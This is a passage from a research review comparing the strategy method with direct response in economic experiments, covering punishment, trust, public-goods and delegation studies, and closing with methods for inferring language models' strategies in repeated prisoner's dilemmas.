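| Oxoby and McLeish | Offer of 2 out of 10 | 61% | 100% |
| Oxoby and McLeish | Offer of 1 out of 10 | 63% | 100% |

In the 2003 deception experiment, lying roughly doubled punishment under both methods, and so did switching from the strategy method to direct response. An experimenter who wanted to know whether people punish liars more would reach the same conclusion either way. One who wanted to know how often they punish liars would get answers that differ by a factor of two. (Brandts and Charness call the difference in levels significant, though they describe the tests they quote as tests of whether deception leads to more punishment.)

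A fifth experiment, by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), let players in three-person prisoner's dilemmas take points from each other afterwards. About the same percentage of cooperators punished under both methods, but their sanctions on defectors were nearly twice as large under direct response (p = 0.018).

Punishment was higher under direct response in all five experiments, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if both directions were equally likely. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because in several of the experiments only some measures point that way. When Brosig and colleagues raised the cost of punishing to 7 marks, the difference between the methods disappeared, perhaps because hardly anyone punished at that price. Oxoby and McLeish found no significant difference in overall acceptance, which was 81.5% under the strategy method and 76.7% under direct response, and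 the survey has no significance test for the low offers. Brandts and Charness could make 24 comparisons in the data of Güth and colleagues, and none was significant even at the 10% level.

The total of five also depends on what counts as punishment. The survey's appendix counts rejecting an offer as punishment in the two ultimatum experiments above, but it codes two other ultimatum comparisons as involving no punishment, although responders could reject offers in those too. Both of those comparisons found no difference.

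Other ultimatum experiments found the opposite. Responders in both of Chen and Schonger's ultimatum experiments rejected more offers under the strategy method, and they cite an analysis of 66 studies by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) in which the strategy method lowered acceptance by 13%. Chen and Schonger's three-player prisoner's dilemma resembles the one Falk and colleagues used, yet participants took more points from defectors under the strategy method. The price of punishing may be part of the reason, but nobody has varied it widely enough to say. Punishers in Chen and Schonger's game gave up one point for each point they deducted, whereas in Brosig's cheap condition, giving up 2 marks took 14 from the first mover.

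### Asking for a minimum

Some of the disagreement about ultimatum games may come from differences between versions of the strategy method. Blount and Bazerman (1996) asked some responders in a $10 ultimatum game for the smallest amount they would accept, and gave others a series of choices about specific hypothetical offers. The median minimum was $5.00 in the first group and $2.50 in the second, and the means were $4.00 and $2.33 (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). At least half of the first group would therefore have rejected a $3 offer that at least half of the second would have accepted.

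Blount and Bazerman's explanation is that people care less about fairness when they choose between two outcomes than when they consider each separately. A responder choosing between $3 and nothing can see that rejecting the offer on principle would cost her $3. When she names a minimum, she is more likely to ask what a decent offer would be. If that is right, a direct responder should behave more like someone judging single offers than someone naming a minimum, because she also chooses between a definite sum and nothing.

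In Chen and Schonger's laboratory experiment in Magdeburg, some responders stated the minimum offer they would accept, and others marked whether they would accept each possible offer. For the same offer, acceptance was 4.3 percentage points lower among those who stated a minimum. Blount and Bazerman found a much larger effect in the same direction. Twelve of the sixteen strategy-method ultimatum games that Chen and Schonger collected in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method* asked for a minimum, so that question could explain some of the responders' apparent toughness in those games. It can't explain the gap in Chen and Schonger's online experiment, where responders marked each offer separately.

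### Trust and reward

The results on kindness are also mixed. In Casari and Cason's simplified trust game, responders who received 50 units returned an average of 12.6 under direct response and 7.4 under the strategy method (p = 0.026). The first mover gave up 10 units to make this possible, so trusting was profitable on average only under direct response. The share of responders who returned nothing was 50% higher under the strategy method, and the share who returned half of the available surplus was more than three times as high under direct response.

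Chen and Schonger found a difference in the same direction in their online trust game. But Solnick (2007) found almost no difference. Responders returned 30.8% under the strategy method, in which they stated an answer for each of eleven possible amounts, and 29.6% under direct response. Having players pass each other actual dollar bills instead of writing amounts down had a much larger effect, cutting the percentage returned by more than half.

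Brandts and Charness identified six studies of reward or cooperation. Casari and Cason's study found significantly more of this behavior under direct response than under the strategy method. The 2003 deception experiment found slightly more, with 23.1% of responders rewarding a good action under direct response and 17.1% under the strategy method, but the difference was not significant. The other four studies found no difference.

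### Which studies found a difference

Thirteen of the 29 comparisons asked people for at most two contingent choices, and all four that found a clear difference were among them. None of the 16 that asked for three or more found a clear difference, although six had mixed results. One might have expected the reverse, since people can imagine two situations more vividly than thirteen. Brandts and Charness cautiously conclude that differences are more likely when people make fewer contingent choices.

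This may have little to do with the number of choices itself. Two of the four studies gave people a simple chance to punish somebody and a third let them repay trust, while many of the longer lists came from studies of auctions, markets and insurance decisions. The coding is also rough, because it counts a complete rule for forecasting share prices as one choice. Chen and Schonger also later found a difference in an ultimatum game with a fairly long list of possible offers, in steps of 5 cents from a total of 50.

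Three of the four studies had people decide only once. That would fit the idea that differences fade with experience, but the pattern is not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.535). A pricing experiment by Kübler and Müller shows that experience doesn't always remove the differences. Over fifteen rounds, pairs of firms that stayed together charged about 23% less on average when the second firm actually saw the first firm's price before setting its own. When the pairs were shuffled every round, prices differed little.

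A treatment effect is a change in behaviour that an experimenter causes by altering something in the game. Brandts and Charness knew of none that had appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. At least one had appeared only under direct response. In the mini-ultimatum games of Güth and colleagues, direct responders were marginally less likely to reject an unfair proposal when the proposer's alternative was a nearly equal split rather than an exactly equal one, and this difference did not appear under the strategy method. If the pattern is general, an effect that the strategy method detects is probably real, but an effect that it misses may be real too.

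Chen and Schonger give some reason to think that an experimenter using only one of the methods could get the direction of an effect wrong. In their three-player dilemma, they tried to heighten players' feelings by replacing the word "group" with "team" and the purple background with a red one. Among players who punished at all, this raised deductions by 3.2 points under direct response and lowered them by 1.7 under the strategy method. The increase was not significant, but the difference between the two changes was.

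### A much larger experiment

Most of these experiments had dozens or a few hundred participants. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (Roel and Chen, 2026) had more than 8,000, recruited through Amazon's online labour market. They played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game in which the proposer chose between only two offers. The experimenters randomly varied whether players used the strategy method or the direct-response method. They also varied players' expectations by giving them information about how first movers had behaved.

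The strategy method did not appear to change how often second movers rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers. Roel and Chen interpret these last two choices as mistakes, since it is hard to see why someone would pay to reward a defector or give up half of the money to spite a fair proposer. On their reading, the strategy method makes people's answers more accurate without changing their preferences.

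Carelessness could produce this result. Suppose one direct responder in ten clicks "accept" or "reject" at random, and nobody does so on a sheet that shows both situations. If 2% of people really want to reject a fair offer, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8% of direct responders will reject it. If 30% really want to reject an unfair offer, 32% will. Carelessness more than triples the first figure and barely changes the second, so mistakes are easiest to see where nearly everybody agrees on the right answer.

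The experiment's size makes the lack of a difference in rejections and rewards much more informative than it was in the earlier studies. Chen and Roel's (2019) registered plan, *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, was to recruit 4,000 people, with three times as many in each direct-response group as in each strategy-method group because a direct responder reveals only one answer. They wanted to be able to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. They also planned to double the sample if the order of the games affected behaviour, which may be why the sample grew. The experiment would probably have detected a gap like the ones in the table above.

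This is the best single piece of evidence for the strategy method in simple games, but it doesn't show that the smaller studies were wrong about their own games. Neither of the games it tested offered the kind of cheap, separate punishment that Brosig and colleagues used, and strangers playing online for modest sums may not get very angry.

### Emotion

Economists often call direct response "hot" and the strategy method "cold", on the idea that an unfair offer from an actual person makes people angry and an offer listed on a sheet does not. There is good evidence that anger affects rejections in general. *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020) reviews experiments in which responders accepted more low offers if they had to wait before answering and rejected more if they had to answer quickly. Responders also rejected more when a person had chosen the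 division than when an algorithm had picked it at random.

Aina and colleagues then tested whether anger explains the difference between the methods. They used a mini-ultimatum game in which the proposer either chose a fair division, which took effect automatically, or made a greedy offer, which the responder could reject. In the theory they were testing, frustration is the gap between the payoff a responder expected and the payoff from accepting the greedy offer. Suppose the fair division is worth m to the responder and the greedy offer is worth ℓ. If he expects the fair division with probability q and plans to accept the greedy offer otherwise, his expected payoff is qm + (1 − q)ℓ, so his frustration at the greedy offer is q(m − ℓ). Someone filling in a sheet hasn't received an offer yet, so it can't frustrate them.

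As the theory predicts, the experimenters found more rejections under direct response. Direct responders who more strongly expected the fair division were more inclined to reject the greedy offer. The experimenters also raised m for some players, which should have made direct responders angrier without affecting responders under the other method, but it made no significant difference under either. This was the experiment's most direct test of disappointment, because the link between expectations and rejections could have another cause. People who believe strongly in fairness may both expect it from others and insist on it.

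Emotion is a natural explanation for the extra punishment that Brosig and colleagues found and for the rejected low offers in Oxoby and McLeish's experiment. Gratitude could similarly explain why Casari and Cason's direct responders returned more. But anger in the moment should not make people reject more offers on a sheet than in person, and Chen and Schonger's responders did. Anger also does not easily explain the results of an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, in which a principal could impose a minimum level of performance on an agent. Agents might resent this, and they provided less on average when it happened, but the drop was at least as large under the strategy method (from 23.0 to 17.5) as under direct response (from 23.6 to 19.6).

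Comparing studies by how emotional they are has not helped much to explain when the two methods give different results. Brandts and Charness judged that 22 of their 29 comparisons involved emotions, and all four clear differences came from those 22. But four comparisons picked at random from the 29 would all be emotional about 31% of the time.

Brosig and colleagues suggest that emotions may also depend on whether people play both roles. An earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness found no difference between the methods in the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken. In that experiment, each person played once as first mover and once as responder. Knowing that you will soon be in the other person's position might make you reflect more and cool down. This is plausible, but experiments on switching roles have given conflicting results.

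### Misunderstanding and mistakes

People may also understand a game better when they play it in sequence, which Casari and Cason suggest as one explanation for their own results. Misunderstanding may well affect particular experiments, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. It should matter most in complicated games, yet the clear differences in the survey come from games with only one or two contingent choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma studied by Reuben and Suetens, people had to condition their choices on both the other player's move and whether the round was the last, and the results were practically identical across methods (p = 0.992).

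Mistakes better explain some results. If seeing several situations side by side helps people notice an odd answer, policies stated in advance should be more consistent than behaviour. Roel and Chen's results fit this, as do Rapoport and Fuller's. Rapoport and Fuller studied bidding between a buyer and a seller, and found that bids stated in advance for a list of possible values less often broke the rule that a higher value should mean a higher bid.

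But random errors can't turn a punishment rate of zero into 42% unless most people are choosing at random. Mistakes also don't always seem to be rarer on the sheet. In Magdeburg, the difference between Chen and Schonger's two groups grew with the size of the offer, and people filling in sheets failed to accept offers that almost anyone should want. That looks like carelessness with the sheet. In their online experiment, the difference shrank as offers rose, which looks more like a real reluctance to accept low offers in advance.

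### Reasoning about hypothetical events

People also have trouble working out what would be true if some event occurred. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa had people vote alongside two computers on whether a hidden ball was red or blue. The computers knew the colour and always voted red for a red ball, but they sometimes voted red for a blue one too. A person's vote decides the outcome only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue, so the person should always vote blue. Many people who missed this when everyone voted at once got it right when they saw the computers' votes first.

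In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (2019), Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa studied why reasoning through contingencies is hard by having people bid for a firm whose value they didn't know. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, is worth 50% more to the bidder, and is sold if the bid is at least the owner's value. A bid of 20 buys only the cheap firm, for a gain of 10. A bid of 120 gains 60 on the expensive firm but loses 90 on the cheap one, so 20 is better. In another version there are two firms, one of each value, and the bid applies to both. The arithmetic is the same, but more people found the best bid. People were better at thinking through the two cases when both were certain to happen than when only one would.

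This is a reason to expect the methods to differ in votes, auctions and markets, where people need to infer something from the fact that an event has happened. It doesn't explain much about fairness games. A responder considering an offer of $2 has nothing to deduce from it, because she already knows what accepting and rejecting would pay. A sheet also makes some of the reasoning easier for her by listing each situation separately, which a single vote or bid does not.

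A version of the idea does apply to fairness games. Chen and Roel conjectured that people filling in a sheet can't answer each line fully independently, so what they expect the first mover to do affects their answers on the other lines. Someone who expects selfishness would then be less generous even towards a cooperator, and might reject even a fair offer. They also considered the opposite possibility, that people use the lines they think unlikely to matter to show themselves, or others, that they are nice to nice people and nasty to nasty ones.

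If people's answers for one case carried over to the other, the strategy method should produce more kindness towards defectors among people who expect cooperation, and more rejections of fair offers among people who expect greed. In the experiment, it reduced both kinds of answer overall. Some carryover could still exist, too small to outweigh the drop in mistakes, but it doesn't seem to be an important problem when people answer for only two cases.

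## How far people follow the policies they have stated

Most of the experiments so far compared one group's stated choices with another group's actions. The two groups can have the same average even if many people depart from their own plans, as long as the departures cancel out. Something like this happened in a trust game by Fong and colleagues, included in Brandts and Charness's survey. Eighty responders stated how much they would send back in each of three cases, then learned which case they were in and could change their answer. Twelve (15%) did, six sending more than planned and six sending less. A comparison of averages would probably have missed these changes.

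### Getting a plan and a choice from the same person

Experimenters can ask a person for a policy first and then let them play. In a study by Hommes and colleagues, students wrote complete rules for forecasting a share price, revised them over eight weeks, and then made forecasts themselves in a laboratory market. The correlation between the rules' forecasts and the students' own averaged 0.85. That is high, but correlation doesn't detect a constant difference, so a student who always forecast 5 more than her rule would still have a correlation of 1. Writing a rule may also change how people play afterwards, by making them think harder or want to be consistent.

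A study can also observe people's choices first and ask for their policy afterwards. In Rapoport and Fuller's experiment, buyers and sellers bid in 25 rounds and then listed a bid for each of 25 possible values. The two sets of bids were significantly correlated. But people who have just played can write down what they remember doing, so agreement is weaker evidence that they were following a plan than it is when they state the policy first.

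Sonnemans compared people's decisions with the strategies they had written. Each of 31 people had an item to sell to a computer. They could pay for additional random bids and stop at any time, selling at the highest bid so far. In each of 20 periods, they first made the decisions themselves, and then their strategy was applied to the same sequence of bids. Either result could determine their pay, so they had reason to take both seriously.

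In a third design, people state a policy, learn which situation has occurred, and can then revise the policy. Responders in Armantier's ultimatum game named a minimum acceptable offer and could change it after seeing the actual offer. The computer accepted a change only half the time, so they had an incentive to choose the minimum carefully. Fong and colleagues reminded responders of their plan and charged them 4% of their endowment to change it. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked people whether they would insure their money at each of seven possible levels of wealth, then told them which level they had and let them change their choice.

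Offerman and colleagues collected both a choice and a strategy from each player in a game between generations. Each player either cooperates or defects, and earns an amount that depends on that choice and the next player's. Mutual cooperation pays 50 and mutual defection 30, but defecting pays 15 or 20 more than cooperating, whatever the next player does. In one version, the experimenters recommended a grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and always defects after that.

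| Study | Comparison | Departures from the stated policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offerman and colleagues, baseline | Choice and strategy | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| Offerman and colleagues, strategy recommended | Choice and strategy | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| Sonnemans | Decisions by hand and by strategy on the same bids | 8.2% |
| Armantier | Chance to revise | 5.9% |
| Fong and colleagues | Chance to revise for a fee | 12 of 80 (15%) |
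| Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre | Chance to revise | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

People who departed from the recommended strategy usually did so by forgiving, that is, by cooperating when the rule they had chosen called for defection. With such small groups, the rise from three departures to eight isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). A recommendation could easily lead to more departures, though, since people may adopt a rule without thinking through what it will require of them.

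Armantier's responders seem to have relented too. They revised most often when the offer was just below their minimum, presumably to accept it. Neither result fits the idea that emotion in the moment makes people punish more than they planned to.

The revision rate in Armantier's experiment was 5.9% overall, but it fell steeply over time. Just over half of the revisions came in the first 10 of 60 rounds, which works out to about 18% of decisions in those rounds and 3.4% afterwards. The overall rate also includes generous offers that gave nobody a reason to revise. The rate for offers just below the minimum would be more useful to an evaluator, and it was probably much higher.

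A different limitation of Sonnemans's figure is that 91.8% agreement could come from people who follow their strategies with occasional lapses, or from people who consistently use slightly different ones. Suppose bids are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and someone's written strategy is to sell at the first bid of 50 or more. When she decides by hand, she sells at the first bid of 45 or more. The bid she accepts is equally likely to be any of the 56 numbers from 45 to 100, and her written strategy would also accept 51 of those. She therefore agrees with her strategy 91% of the time, although she never follows it.

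### How much inconsistency to expect

Fong and colleagues were not worried by 12 changes out of 80, because Harless and Camerer had estimated in 1994, from choices between gambles, that people's natural error rate is 15 to 25%. This is the rate at which people pick the option they like less even though their preferences haven't changed.

An error rate is hard to compare with the results of these studies because it describes a single answer, whereas a departure is a disagreement between two. With an error rate of 15% on a two-option question, two independent answers will disagree about 26% of the time. With an error rate of 25%, they will disagree about 38% of the time. By this standard, everyone in the table except perhaps Offerman's advised players was very consistent.

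But Fong's responders saw their earlier answer and had to pay to change it, so their two answers were not independent. A careless person would have left the first answer alone, so most of the twelve changes were probably deliberate, though some may have corrected a mistake in the original plan. Error rates also depend on how difficult the choice is. People are more likely to waver between two similar gambles than over an offer of half the money. The noise floor for the same people and questions would be a better comparison, but Brandts and Charness don't report one for any of these studies.

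A chance to revise may also make people look more consistent than they are. Their earlier answer can act as an anchor, and a fee for revising discourages small changes. Brandts and Charness note that people may not like to change their minds, which could explain why only two of the 63 people in the insurance experiment did. But people who know they can revise may take less care over the original plan, and so revise it more often. The bias toward consistency is probably stronger when the experimenter displays the old answer and asks whether to keep it. An evaluator who wants to know what someone would do without that reminder should let them choose afresh.

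### Stated and actual cooperation

Public-goods experiments test this more thoroughly because they compare many choices with a detailed policy. Members of a group decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor would earn more by keeping the money. Fischbacher et al. (2001) asked people to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, meaning they would contribute more if others did.

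In ordinary play, everyone contributes at the same time, so nobody knows the others' average when choosing. To predict a player's contribution, an experimenter therefore needs to know what average she expects, and then look up the entry for that average in her table. Suppose she wrote 8 for an average of 10 and 4 for an average of 5. If her contribution falls from 8 to 4 during the game, she may still be following her table exactly, but now expect an average of 5 instead of 10. An experimenter who ignored her expectations would mistake this for a departure from her table. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, use tables and expectations together to explain why cooperation varies with the size of the group and the return on contributions.

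In 2006, Fischbacher and Gächter had groups of four fill in tables with 21 entries and also make ordinary contributions, for ten periods each. They varied the order between sessions. Average contributions were almost identical under the two methods. Most individuals also contributed within two tokens of what their tables implied in at least seven of the ten periods. A random contribution would have at most a 24% chance of being that close in any one period.

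In a later study, *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) also compared both methods in the same people. Those whose tables showed conditional cooperation also cooperated conditionally in direct play, and free riders contributed less than everyone else. This is good evidence that the tables sort people into the right types, but weaker evidence about exact amounts, since free riders could contribute less than others and still give more than the zero in their tables.

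Experience seems to matter here, as it did in Armantier's experiment. Fischbacher and colleagues found inconsistent behaviour mainly in the first part of their experiment. Behaviour was more consistent in the late periods of the repeated game and in a one-shot game. People may have been inconsistent early on because they were still working out what they wanted to do, which would mean their first stated policies were provisional.

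Following a plan could be harder in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the right move depends on earlier rounds. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied games that had a fixed probability of continuing after each round. People first played without writing plans. They then wrote memory-1 plans, which depend only on the previous round, while still choosing their own moves. Finally, their plans determined their moves. Asking for plans had a negligible effect on behaviour. Common plans included always defecting, grim trigger (cooperating until someone defects, then always defecting), and tit-for-tat (cooperating at first, then copying the other player's last move).

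Written as memory-1 plans, grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ in only one of five entries, the move after defecting against someone who cooperated. Two people with these plans would cooperate indefinitely, and nobody could tell from their moves who had which plan. The lack of an effect on play makes the written plans more credible. But five entries can't express a policy of forgiving only the first defection, so some differences between plan and play may come from the form people had to fill in.

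### People who program a delegate

People who program an agent to act for them are writing a binding policy. Some researchers hoped that such programs could replace people in simulations of markets and negotiations, but this would work only if people programmed agents to act as they would themselves. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) describes mixed evidence on whether they do. Some studies found no difference between people's behavior and that of their programs. In a study by Grosz and colleagues, however, people negotiated more aggressively through a program than in person, and in one by Elmalech and colleagues, programs came closer than people did to the predictions of game theory.

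In experiments with ultimatum and similar games, de Melo and colleagues found that people were fairer when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly. They explain this by saying that programming resembles the strategy method, and that a norm such as fairness gives people a consistent way to answer for every situation at once. They also found that people were less fair towards someone else's agent than towards a person, so the two effects oppose each other when both sides use agents.

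The three researchers followed this up in 2019 with a prisoner's dilemma about whether to turn off a car's air conditioning. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 people played ten rounds in groups of four. Half programmed their car in advance, and they cooperated more than the half who decided in the moment. The effect persisted in an experiment where people could reprogram during play, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. This is evidence against the explanation that programming ties people to a cooperative choice they would otherwise abandon. Another experiment suggested that programming made people pay less attention to short-term selfish rewards.

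In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) show more clearly what a fixed policy can get wrong. They put 460 people into groups of four, gave each person 40 coins, and set each group a target of 80 coins for its common account over ten rounds. If a group missed the target, its members had a 50% chance of losing their remaining coins. Some people chose a contribution each round. Others programmed an agent by specifying an opening contribution, a response to each average contribution by the other group members, and a second set of responses to use once the common account reached a level they chose.

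When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups playing for themselves reached the target. Only about half of the groups with agents did, although both kinds of group contributed similar amounts on average. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the agents contributed more than people did and overshot the target in the first game, with an average of almost 92 coins. Success rates with these options did not differ significantly.

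Some of this imprecision came from the limits of the agents' programs. A person who sees 77 coins in the account before the last round knows that the group needs three more. But the programming table had no entry for the round number, so nobody could tell an agent to make up a shortfall at the end. As a result, a person could want to reach the target and still write a policy that missed it.

Terrucha and colleagues then had the same groups play an unannounced second game, and let the programmers revise their agents first. Programmers whose group had failed raised their contributions far more than those whose group had succeeded. Among people playing for themselves, groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded, though only seven of the 44 groups had failed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that failure with agents was a mistake that people then tried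 to correct. The programmers also had the advantage of having seen each other's programs. Most agents contributed roughly the same amount throughout the game, but only 16 of the 284 people who used agents had programmed a truly fixed contribution in the first game. Someone looking at the programs could therefore see that a low contributor might have given more in a different group.

These studies show that delegation changes behaviour on average, but they mostly compare people who programmed an agent with people who did not. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a larger comparison that Terrucha and Nils Köbis have planned, with 3,200 participants. In four games, participants decide for themselves, have to delegate to an AI agent, and choose whether to delegate.

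### Written instructions or example choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's instructions with their own later choices. In their experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Afterwards, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs. They did not know these choices would be used to check the agents, so they had no particular reason to stick to what they had written.

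Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and measured how often it predicted the later choices.

| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written prompt. The full set of choices had a small but statistically significant advantage over the prompt, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

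The prompts failed to predict 29% of choices, but not all of these misses were people violating their own instructions. Some come from gaps in the prompts, some from the model's reading of them, and some from people who would not choose the same way twice. Predictions based on all 13 earlier choices were only three percentage points more accurate, and a standard economic model fitted to those choices reached 75%, so most of the misses probably have little to do with the prompts. Where one option was clearly better, the prompts predicted 95% of choices and the earlier choices 99%.

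Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in describing their preferences. Prompts that Claude wrote from the same choices did almost as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's own, but length alone doesn't explain why they did better, because prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's.

Instructions worked worst for people whose preferences were hard to summarise. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under expected utility theory the preference should not reverse. People can easily make such choices without being able to state the rule behind them. For each reversal of this general kind in a person's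 earlier choices, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower with the prompt, but only 2.6 points lower with the choices.

People were also poor judges of which method better predicted their choices. Earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the prompt did for 28%, with ties for the rest. Among participants without a tie, 56% picked the better method when asked which should guide an agent acting for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

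## Inferring a model's policy from its moves

When Claude predicted people's lottery choices from thirteen earlier ones, it was inferring a policy from behaviour. Evaluators can do the same with a language model by letting it play, recording its moves, and looking for the policy that best explains them. This avoids the risk that the model will misdescribe its own policy, but the evaluator learns only how it acts in the situations that come up during play.

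Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used a procedure that later studies have largely kept. Their software sent the model the rules of the game, a record of the rounds so far, and a question asking for the next move. After both players answered, the software added their moves and scores to the record and sent the updated prompt, for ten rounds in all. The moves had the neutral names F and J so that a word like "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice.

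In the prisoner's dilemma, one scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which looks like grim trigger. It did the same when the researchers reordered the options, renamed them or changed the points to dollars. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three. So a policy inferred under one description of the game may not hold under another.

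A strange move can also come from misreading the record. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) checked for this by asking three models about the rules, past moves and running totals after every round of three 100-round games. The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 had trouble with the totals until the researchers added them to the prompt.

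### Fitting strategies to a record of play

The standard tool for the last step is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) to study people. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and works out what each would have done at every point in the recorded games. The method assumes that a player follows one of the candidates but makes the wrong move with some fixed probability γ. If m of a player's n moves match strategy k, then

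P(moves | k) = (1 − γ)^m · γ^(n − m)

Different players may follow different strategies, so let π_k be the share who follow strategy k. The method finds the shares and the error probability that maximise

Σ_i ln( Σ_k π_k · P(moves of player i | k) )

Suppose the candidates are tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and the opponent plays C, C, D, C, C (C for cooperate, D for defect). Tit-for-tat would play C, C, C, D, C, and an unconditional cooperator would play C every time. The model plays C, C, C, D, C. If each move has probability γ = 0.1 of departing from the policy, the likelihood is 0.9^5 = 0.590 for tit-for-tat and 0.9^4 × 0.1 = 0.066 for unconditional cooperation. The model's moves are nine times as likely under tit-for-tat because the two policies predict different moves only in round four, where the model defected.

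Now suppose the model plays 100 such games, defecting in round four in 70 of them and cooperating everywhere else. The best fit is γ = 0, with 70% tit-for-tat and 30% unconditional cooperation. If 100 people had each played one game, this would suggest 70 of one type and 30 of the other. But all 100 games came from one model, which may follow one of the two strategies throughout each game or retaliate with probability 0.7 whenever the opponent defects. Distinguishing these explanations requires at least two opponent defections per game. With two, a model that keeps to one strategy per game will retaliate both times in 70% of games and neither time in 30%. A model that randomises after each defection will retaliate twice in 49%, once in 42% and neither time in 9%.

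The method also can't find a strategy that is missing from the list. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used six candidates, while an earlier study whose design they followed used 24. They chose a short list partly because their games were short, and a long list can fit chance patterns in the data.

### When different strategies make the same moves

Against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all cooperate in every round. Each has the same likelihood, so dividing the shares differently among them doesn't change the total likelihood. Playing more rounds with this partner doesn't help, because the three strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection.

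This is a practical problem because language models often cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 180 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Some could chat with it before each game, some before every round, and some not at all. Only rounds that follow a defection can separate the candidate policies that start by cooperating. Such rounds made up 46.5% of rounds without chat, but only about 16% with either kind of chat.

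The strategies fitted to GPT-5.2 itself varied a lot between conditions:

| Condition | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Unconditional cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chat | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| Chat before each game | 47% | 43% | 5% |
| Chat before every round | 64% | 0% | 23% |

Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the different histories GPT-5.2 met, not to a change in its policy. It opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of games in every condition. Their explanation is plausible, but the chat may have mattered too. The people and GPT-5.2 together stated a grim-trigger rule in 10.4% of their chat contributions when they talked only before each game, and in 0.9% when they talked before every round. The estimates follow the same pattern. GPT-5.2 may sometimes have kept to a rule it had announced. If so, it had one policy throughout, but that policy depended on the conversation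 as well as the moves.

An evaluator who reads the transcripts instead of using statistics may see more punishment than there is. In the experiments in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people tried to work out strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted the records equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes.

### Conditional cooperation rates

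A simpler approach is to skip the candidates and count how often the model cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. This gives all but the opening move of the five entries in a memory-1 strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, call these four rates a strategic fingerprint. They ran seven tournaments in which models played each other and simple programs, and collected almost 32,000 decisions with a written explanation for each.

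The fingerprints differed between models and also changed with the other players in the tournament. The table shows how often two models cooperated in the round after they had cooperated and their opponent had defected. All three tournaments had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Other players | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten kinds of program | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a random player put back in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% |
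| Claude 3 Haiku, one adaptive program and a random player | 47.3% | 9.1% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the higher rates in the second row as adaptation to a noisier tournament. But the models saw only the record of their current match, so they could not know how noisy the tournament was. More likely, they respond to more than the previous round. A betrayal after eight rounds of cooperation and one from an opponent that has been defecting at random count as the same contingency in a fingerprint, but a model may well treat them differently. Changing the opponents changes the mix of these histories, so the average rate changes even if the policy stays the same.

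Some situations hardly ever arose. In a tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all decisions were opening moves, which the fingerprint ignores. GPT-4o mini never had to move again after defecting in that tournament, so it has no cooperation rate for that situation. Its 16.7% rate of cooperation after being exploited seems to be based on six occasions, since Payne and Alloui-Cros counted five retaliations.

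### How much play a rare contingency takes

If each play reaches a contingency with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent plays is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

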